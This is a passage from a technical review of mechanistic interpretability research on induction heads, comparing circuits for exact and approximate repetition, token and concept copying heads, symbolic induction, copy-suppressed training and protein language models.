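The circuits transfer, but this may not mean that a model uses one mechanism for all three lengths. Rai and colleagues' experiment with mixed tasks is a reason for caution. They searched for one circuit using equal numbers of prompts from sequence completion and indirect object identification. In GPT-2 small, that circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. The circuits found separately for each task did poorly on the other, scoring −0.47 and 0.24.

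About 27 per cent of the mixed circuit's edges were in both of the separate circuits, 39 per cent were only in the indirect object identification circuit, 32 per cent were only in the sequence completion circuit, and 2 per cent were in neither. The search had mostly combined two circuits within the same size limit, so a single faithful circuit can contain more than one mechanism.

This objection doesn't apply directly to the transfer results. Each of those circuits came from one version of the task, so nothing in the search favored edges that mattered only for another version. If GPT-2 small had a separate mechanism active only for three-name matches, the circuit found on one-name prompts should have failed on the three-name prompts. The model may still use several mechanisms on every prompt, such as the single-token and whole-word copying heads, and every circuit may include parts of them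 all.

Rai and colleagues grouped the sequence completion prompts by their important edges, without using their labels. In GPT-2 small, 189 of the 196 prompts in one group were one-name prompts. In Llama the figure was 199 of 200, while in Qwen the three versions were mixed together. So in two models the grouping separated one-name prompts from the others, even though their circuits transfer in both directions. The models may process these prompts somewhat differently, but the separation could also arise because the one-name prompts have an extra complete copy, or because their counterfactual prompts change different places in the list.

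Different circuits are equally weak evidence of different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found average overlaps of 0.50 to 0.61 between circuits for different match lengths, but even circuits found on two halves of the same dataset had an overlap of only 0.58. Two random selections of 5 per cent of the edges would have an overlap of 0.026. An overlap of 0.50 is therefore weak evidence that longer matches need a different mechanism.

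Other work suggests that this problem is general. Rai and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2026) found that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task. They also cite Li and Subramani (2026), who studied how consistent circuits are across examples and how specific they are to a task. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe an exhaustive search by Méloux and colleagues (2025) in small networks trained on logical functions. The search found many circuits that made no errors, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with the size of the network.

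A more direct test would be to remove the circuit found on one-name prompts and see whether the model can still complete the three-name prompts. Transfer shows that a circuit is sufficient for another version of the task, but the model could have a second route that a transfer test wouldn't reveal. If accuracy on the longer matches also fell to zero, a second route would be much less likely. Researchers could test vocabularies the same way, by removing a circuit found with common words and testing the model on rare ones.

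## What models do when the repeat is only approximate

Rewording only one copy can remove the exact match that sequence completion needs, but a model may still continue the text sensibly. After "The physician purchased an automobile. The doctor bought a", a good continuation is "car", although neither "a" nor "car" has appeared earlier as a word. Olsson and colleagues write approximate completion as [A*][B*] … [A] → [B], where A* and B* resemble A and B in some representation inside the model. Exact completion is the special case where A* is identical to A and B* to B.

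Either half of the induction mechanism, the matching or the copying, can be approximate. In the car example, the model has to match "an" with "a", or "purchased" with "bought", and then turn "automobile" into "car". In other prompts, only the matching is approximate, and the model can copy the answer directly from the prompt. Results from one kind of prompt may not apply to the other.

### Heads that copy random tokens and also translate

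The idea comes from one of the six arguments in the 2022 paper. Olsson and colleagues looked through their 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters for heads that pass the usual tests on repeated random tokens and also do something more abstract. They describe three:

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
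| Pattern matching | 8 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

(Their text puts the pattern-matching head in layer 26, not 8, and nothing in the paper settles which is right.)

Olsson and colleagues gave the model one sentence in English, then in French, then in German. As the model processed a later version, the translation head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation would come next. Its attention moved back and forth a little, because the languages order their words differently and split them into different numbers of tokens. The head didn't always raise the logit of the right translation directly. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process its output first, which would also explain its low copying score.

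The test of the pattern-matching head used lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2". The label depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit, which makes four categories. At each colon, the head put about 65 per cent of its attention on labels from earlier lines of the same category.

Matching the current token exactly doesn't help here, because that token is a colon and every earlier label follows a colon. If the categories are equally common, spreading attention evenly over the labels would put 25 per cent on the right ones. A head that used only whether the last word was an animal or a fruit would reach 50 per cent. At 65 per cent, the head is probably using both words, though far from perfectly. Only the matching is approximate, since the head still copies the label literally.

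Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal. They chose the heads for their interesting behavior and ran no ablations on a model of this size. The examples show that one head can pass the random-token test and also attend by meaning, but they don't show how much of the model's translation depends on such heads.

### Separate heads for tokens and for words

Feucht and colleagues tested this by intervening on four models with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters. To find heads that copy whole words, they used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". Each prompt contained random tokens, the word, the same random tokens again, and then "w". They took one head's output at the last random token, just before the second "w", and inserted it into a run where the first half of the prompt held unrelated tokens. If "ax" then became more likely after "w", the head's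 output had carried information about more than the next token. The head's concept-copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names and phrases.

A similar test, which uses random tokens in place of the word and measures only the next token, gives a token-copying score. This score was uncorrelated with the concept-copying score, and the top-ranked heads on each hardly overlapped. Heads with high token-copying scores tended to attend to the next token, as induction heads do. Heads with high concept-copying scores, which Feucht and colleagues call concept induction heads, tended to attend to the last token of the next word, where models usually store the meaning of the whole word. The division isn't strict, since one of the best token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b also attended to the ends of words.

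For the ablations, the prompt listed ten words and then began a parallel list in the same order. The second list could repeat the first exactly, translate it into English, or give a synonym or antonym for each word. This is the one-sided translation from the earlier table of rewordings, turned into an experiment with 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama-2-7b, removing the top heads of each kind had these effects:

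| Second list | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| The same random tokens | Copying fails | Little change |
| The same English words | Little change | Little change |
| English translations | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Synonyms or antonyms | Little change | Accuracy falls |

Each ablation damages a task that the other spares. If a single set of heads did all the copying, removing it should damage both random-token copying and translation. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the results of removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

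The separation was also weaker when every word was a single token. Feucht and colleagues suggest that token heads can help with meaning in that case. Sequence completion prompts mostly use single-token names, so the two routes may be harder to distinguish there than in the main experiment.

Removing token heads can also turn an exact repetition into an approximate one. With 32 of them ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it had already seen twice. It kept most of the meaning but changed "in many cases have caught myself" to "have caught myself many times" and left out "not without pleasure". Feucht and colleagues chose 32 because ablating that many heads produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether, and they give examples but don't report how often paraphrasing occurs. Even so, the effect is hard to explain if the model has only one way to copy a sentence.

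Concept heads seem to carry a word's meaning without fixing its language. In another test, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt for a different word. The model tended to produce the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. Function-vector heads have outputs that represent the task, and moving those outputs from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made the model translate the German word into English.

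Even these two groups overlap somewhat. In both Llama models, the same head had the highest concept-copying and function-vector scores, and the two scores were weakly correlated in all four models.

### A sentence with a translated first copy

Take the exact repetition "The doctor bought a car. The doctor bought a", where the answer is "car", and reword only its first sentence. (For simplicity, each word counts as one token.)

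| First sentence | Answer by exact matching | Answer a reader expects | Heads that could help with the reader's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor bought a car. | car | car | Token and concept induction heads |
| Le médecin a acheté une voiture. | acheté | car | Concept induction heads, with function-vector heads for the language |
| The physician purchased an automobile. | None | car | Concept induction heads |

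In the French version, "a" (meaning "has") is the same string as the English article, so the two are probably the same token. An induction head that matches one token would then attend from the English "a" to "acheté" and promote it. That completion is correct under the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B], but a reader would reject it.

Suppose a head gives an exact match a score of 5, a match in meaning a score of 3 and everything else 0. (These numbers are again invented.) "Acheté" follows an exact match for "a", and "voiture" follows "une", which means the same as the English article. With 11 positions, "acheté" gets a weight of

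e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³ + 9) = 148.4 / 177.5 ≈ 0.84,

and "voiture" gets only 0.11.

If the head also compares the token before the current one, "bought" matches "acheté" in meaning, and "voiture" gets another 3. Its weight becomes

e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁵ + 9) = 403.4 / 560.8 ≈ 0.72,

while that of "acheté" falls to 0.26. So the familiar mechanism could find the right place, provided its queries and keys represented meanings and it compared more than one token. The head, or something after it, would still have to turn "voiture" into "car".

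In the paraphrased version, no earlier token matches "a" exactly, so token induction heads have nothing to copy. Copying "automobile" would also produce "a automobile". The model has to predict a word that has the same meaning and fits the article.

An experimenter has to decide in advance which answers count as correct. For sequence completion as defined earlier, "car" is an error in the French version, and the paraphrased version has no right answer. For approximate completion, "car" is right, and some synonyms should be too. Feucht and colleagues accepted any of several listed translations when scoring their patched models' output. In the French version, the logit difference between "car" and "acheté" would be a good measure because it directly compares the two kinds of completion.

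*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) suggests that the heads that copy depend heavily on exact wording. It studied the induction heads that Feucht and colleagues had identified in Llama-2-7b, using pairs of sentences that mention the same countries. The heads responded most strongly when the phrase to be repeated had the same surface form in both sentences.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that heads reading far back in novels attend to earlier occurrences of the exact word. In some cases where the heads were right, the occurrence they selected usually had a different token before it than the current one did, and usually wasn't the most recent, so something other than a longer literal match or recency presumably guided the selection. A head can thus require the exact word and still use meaning to select among its occurrences.

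### When only the pattern repeats

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, studied InternLM2-1.8B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They used the name "semantic induction heads" for heads that encode syntactic or semantic relations between tokens. This was an early attempt to extend the concept beyond literal copying, but the name is a little misleading, since a relation between two words needn't involve repetition.

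Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed every shared token and kept only the pattern. Their prompts follow one of two rules, ABA or ABB. With the names used earlier, an ABA prompt would be

David Mary David, John Sam John, Rachel Peter,

and the answer is "Rachel". Each group of three is a consistent renaming of the one before it. The repetition structure is 1 2 1 3 4 3 5 6, with the answer 5.

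Exact matching can't solve this. "Peter" hasn't occurred before, and the current token is actually a separator, because the real prompts put one after each of the first two items in a group. The earlier separators come before Mary, David, Sam, John and Peter, but none comes before Rachel. Llama3-70B still answered 95 per cent of such prompts correctly after two complete examples.

Yang and colleagues propose that the model does this in three stages:

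1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within a group and mark each with its role, A or B.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the earlier groups to predict which role comes next.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token that has this role in the unfinished group and copy it.

To find the heads for the first two stages, they used pairs of prompts in which the same token had different roles. "David Mary David" and "Mary David David" both end in David, but David has role A in the first and role B in the second. If patching a head's output from one prompt into the other changes the answer to fit the other rule, the head must represent the token's role and not just the name. Removing the highest-scoring heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers did this only when almost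 all heads were gone.

Symbolic induction heads are mostly not ordinary induction heads. Across the model's heads, the symbolic score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score but 0.82 with the function-vector score, so symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads may largely be the same heads. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic and ordinary induction use disjoint sets of heads, which is too strong, because a few heads could do both even if the correlation across the whole model is weak. Comparing ordinary induction heads with the retrieval heads would also be useful, since both copy literal tokens.

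The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads mostly reflected roles but still contained some information about the particular tokens. The ablations used only 20 prompts, enough to show a collapse but not to measure small differences.

Li and Webb (2026), in the follow-up *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found a different mechanism for nearly the same task. They trained models with the settings of GPT-2 small from scratch on ABA and ABB prompts with one complete example. Three heads in the first layer became symbol abstraction heads, but the model didn't develop symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. It stored the two tokens of the unfinished group in separate parts of the residual stream at the last position. A rotation that depended on the rule then moved the correct token into the part that determines the output. Induction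 over roles may have been less necessary because the prompts had only one complete example.

Models could answer accurately without using a symbolic mechanism. Li and Webb swapped the average activation for role A with that for role B at the third token, and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. With a training vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, models with at least 95 per cent accuracy switched only 5 per cent of the time. Such models switched 95 per cent of the time with ten rules, and close to 100 per cent with two rules and at least 500 tokens. Models trained on less varied data had apparently learned statistics about particular tokens first, and used roles only after much longer training. Even networks made only of MLPs passed the swapping test, so attention heads aren't necessary for this behaviour.

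### Training a model to copy less

If approximate completion grows out of exact copying, a model that hardly learns to copy should be bad at both. For *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters and left out of the loss every token that exact induction could predict. In "David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary", the second "Mary" is left out because "David Mary" has occurred before, but the second "David" still counts because "Rachel David" has not. Their method, called HAPAX after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text, removed 31.7 per cent of the training tokens from the loss.

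By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66 per cent lower than an ordinary model's. Having fewer tokens to learn from can't explain the gap, because a control model that ignored equally many tokens, chosen at random, scored 93.5 per cent after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7 for the ordinary model and 13.3 for HAPAX. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, compared with only one in the HAPAX model.

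The HAPAX model could still learn tasks from examples. On 34 tasks whose answers must be produced rather than copied, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5 per cent, compared with 20.6 for the ordinary model. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, HAPAX did better, with 22.1 per cent against 15.1. It also still developed concept heads and function-vector heads.

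This is good evidence that those heads don't need strong exact copying to form. In ordinary training they may still go through a copying stage, since Feucht and colleagues found that some of OLMo-2-7b's top concept heads had been token-copying heads earlier. The result is weaker evidence about translation, because both models were poor at translating single words, averaging 6.1 per cent for HAPAX and 4.3 per cent for the ordinary model. HAPAX also didn't eliminate exact copying, so the other heads might have built on a weak version of the same mechanism.

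### Approximate repeats in proteins

The most direct comparison of circuits for exact and approximate repeats comes from protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, and these models treat each amino acid as a token. Many proteins contain a segment twice, and evolution may have changed some amino acids in one copy. Similar amino acids tend to replace each other, so biologists know which replacements are common.

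In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) hid one amino acid in one of the copies and asked the model to restore it. These models read in both directions, so the hidden amino acid can be in either copy. In approximate repeats, up to half of the positions differed between the copies. The hidden amino acid was always the same in both copies, but it was next to one that had changed. As with the labelled lines of Olsson and colleagues, the matching is approximate but the model can copy the answer literally.

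| Kind of repeat | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, random amino acids | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Exact, natural proteins | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Approximate, natural proteins | 79.0% | 79.7% |

In ESM-3, a circuit for exact repeats needed about 14 per cent of the model's components to reach a faithfulness of 0.85, and a circuit for approximate repeats needed about 17 per cent. The approximate-repeat circuit contained most of the exact-repeat circuits and did at least as well as they did on exact repeats. The exact-repeat circuits didn't fully recover performance on approximate repeats.

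In early layers, some attention heads attend to positions a fixed distance away, and some MLP neurons respond to groups of similar amino acids. A few induction heads in the middle layers (7 of the 149 heads that the circuit searches consistently selected) then attend to the aligned position in the other copy and promote the amino acid there. The induction heads seem to serve the same function for both kinds of repeat, and the extra early components help them find the aligned position when the surrounding sequence doesn't match exactly.

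As with the circuits for common and less common words, size may explain part of the one-way transfer. The choice of counterfactual prompt could also hide some of the extra components. Pomerants and colleagues replaced every amino acid in the other copy with its most similar substitute, so their method would assign no importance to a neuron that responds equally to an amino acid and its substitute.

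The comparison with language is also limited because the amino acids in the two copies line up one to one, whereas a paraphrase usually adds and removes words. Pomerants and colleagues tried copies with insertions or deletions, which are closer to paraphrase, but had to leave them out because the models' performance was low and unstable.

### One mechanism or two

Olsson and colleagues suggested two ways the same head could both copy literally and match by meaning. Its general rule might be to match similar things, with exact copying as a special case. Or it might copy literally when it reads tokens directly, and do something more abstract when it reads representations built by earlier layers. Either way, the head would apply the same mechanism to different representations. They said they could not yet prove that induction heads work like this in general.

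The alternative is that approximate completion has its own mechanism, which shares some heads with exact completion. The two readings make different predictions about a circuit found on exact repeats of random tokens:

| Experiment | Same mechanism, richer representations | Different mechanism, some shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| Run only the exact-repeat circuit on approximate repeats | Works partly, because the components that represent meaning may be missing | Works badly |
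| Run only the approximate-repeat circuit on exact repeats | Works | Works badly, unless the shared heads are enough |
| Remove the exact-repeat circuit and test approximate repeats | Fails | Mostly survives |

Researchers would probably start with the transfer test, running the exact-repeat circuit on reworded prompts. This test can't decide between the two readings by itself, because the circuit could do badly under either. A model doesn't need the components that represent meaning to complete a repeated sequence of random tokens, so a circuit search on that task is likely to leave them out, even if the induction heads are the same in both cases. The other two experiments are more informative.

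In protein models, the circuit for approximate repeats also worked on exact repeats, which favours a single mechanism with extra inputs. Feucht and colleagues found that their models could still translate after the token induction heads were removed, which favours separate mechanisms. They removed selected heads rather than a whole circuit, but their experiment is close to the third row of the table.

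These results needn't conflict, since only some of the tasks change the answer token. In the protein repeats the answer is the same token in both copies, so an ordinary induction head can copy it after finding the matching position. A translation needs a different token, which a head that only copies can't supply. The evidence therefore supports a shared mechanism when only the text around the answer changes, and a partly separate one when the answer has to change. The ABA task is even less like exact repetition because its groups share no tokens or meanings, and prefix-matching scores barely predict which heads matter there.

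The translation head from 2022 is hard to classify. On random tokens it attends like an induction head but has little direct copying effect, and it also follows meaning across languages. It could be a concept head that also attends to the next token, as some concept heads in Llama-2-7b do. Ablating it on random lists and on translations would have shown whether both tasks depend on it.

The words in the prompts also affect what an exact-repeat circuit contains. A circuit found on repeated words or sentences may include concept heads and work on translations, unless the search discarded those heads as redundant. A circuit found on random tokens is less likely to include them. If a random-token circuit fails on a translated list, researchers should check whether a circuit found on ordinary words also fails before concluding that the model handles approximate repeats differently from exact ones.
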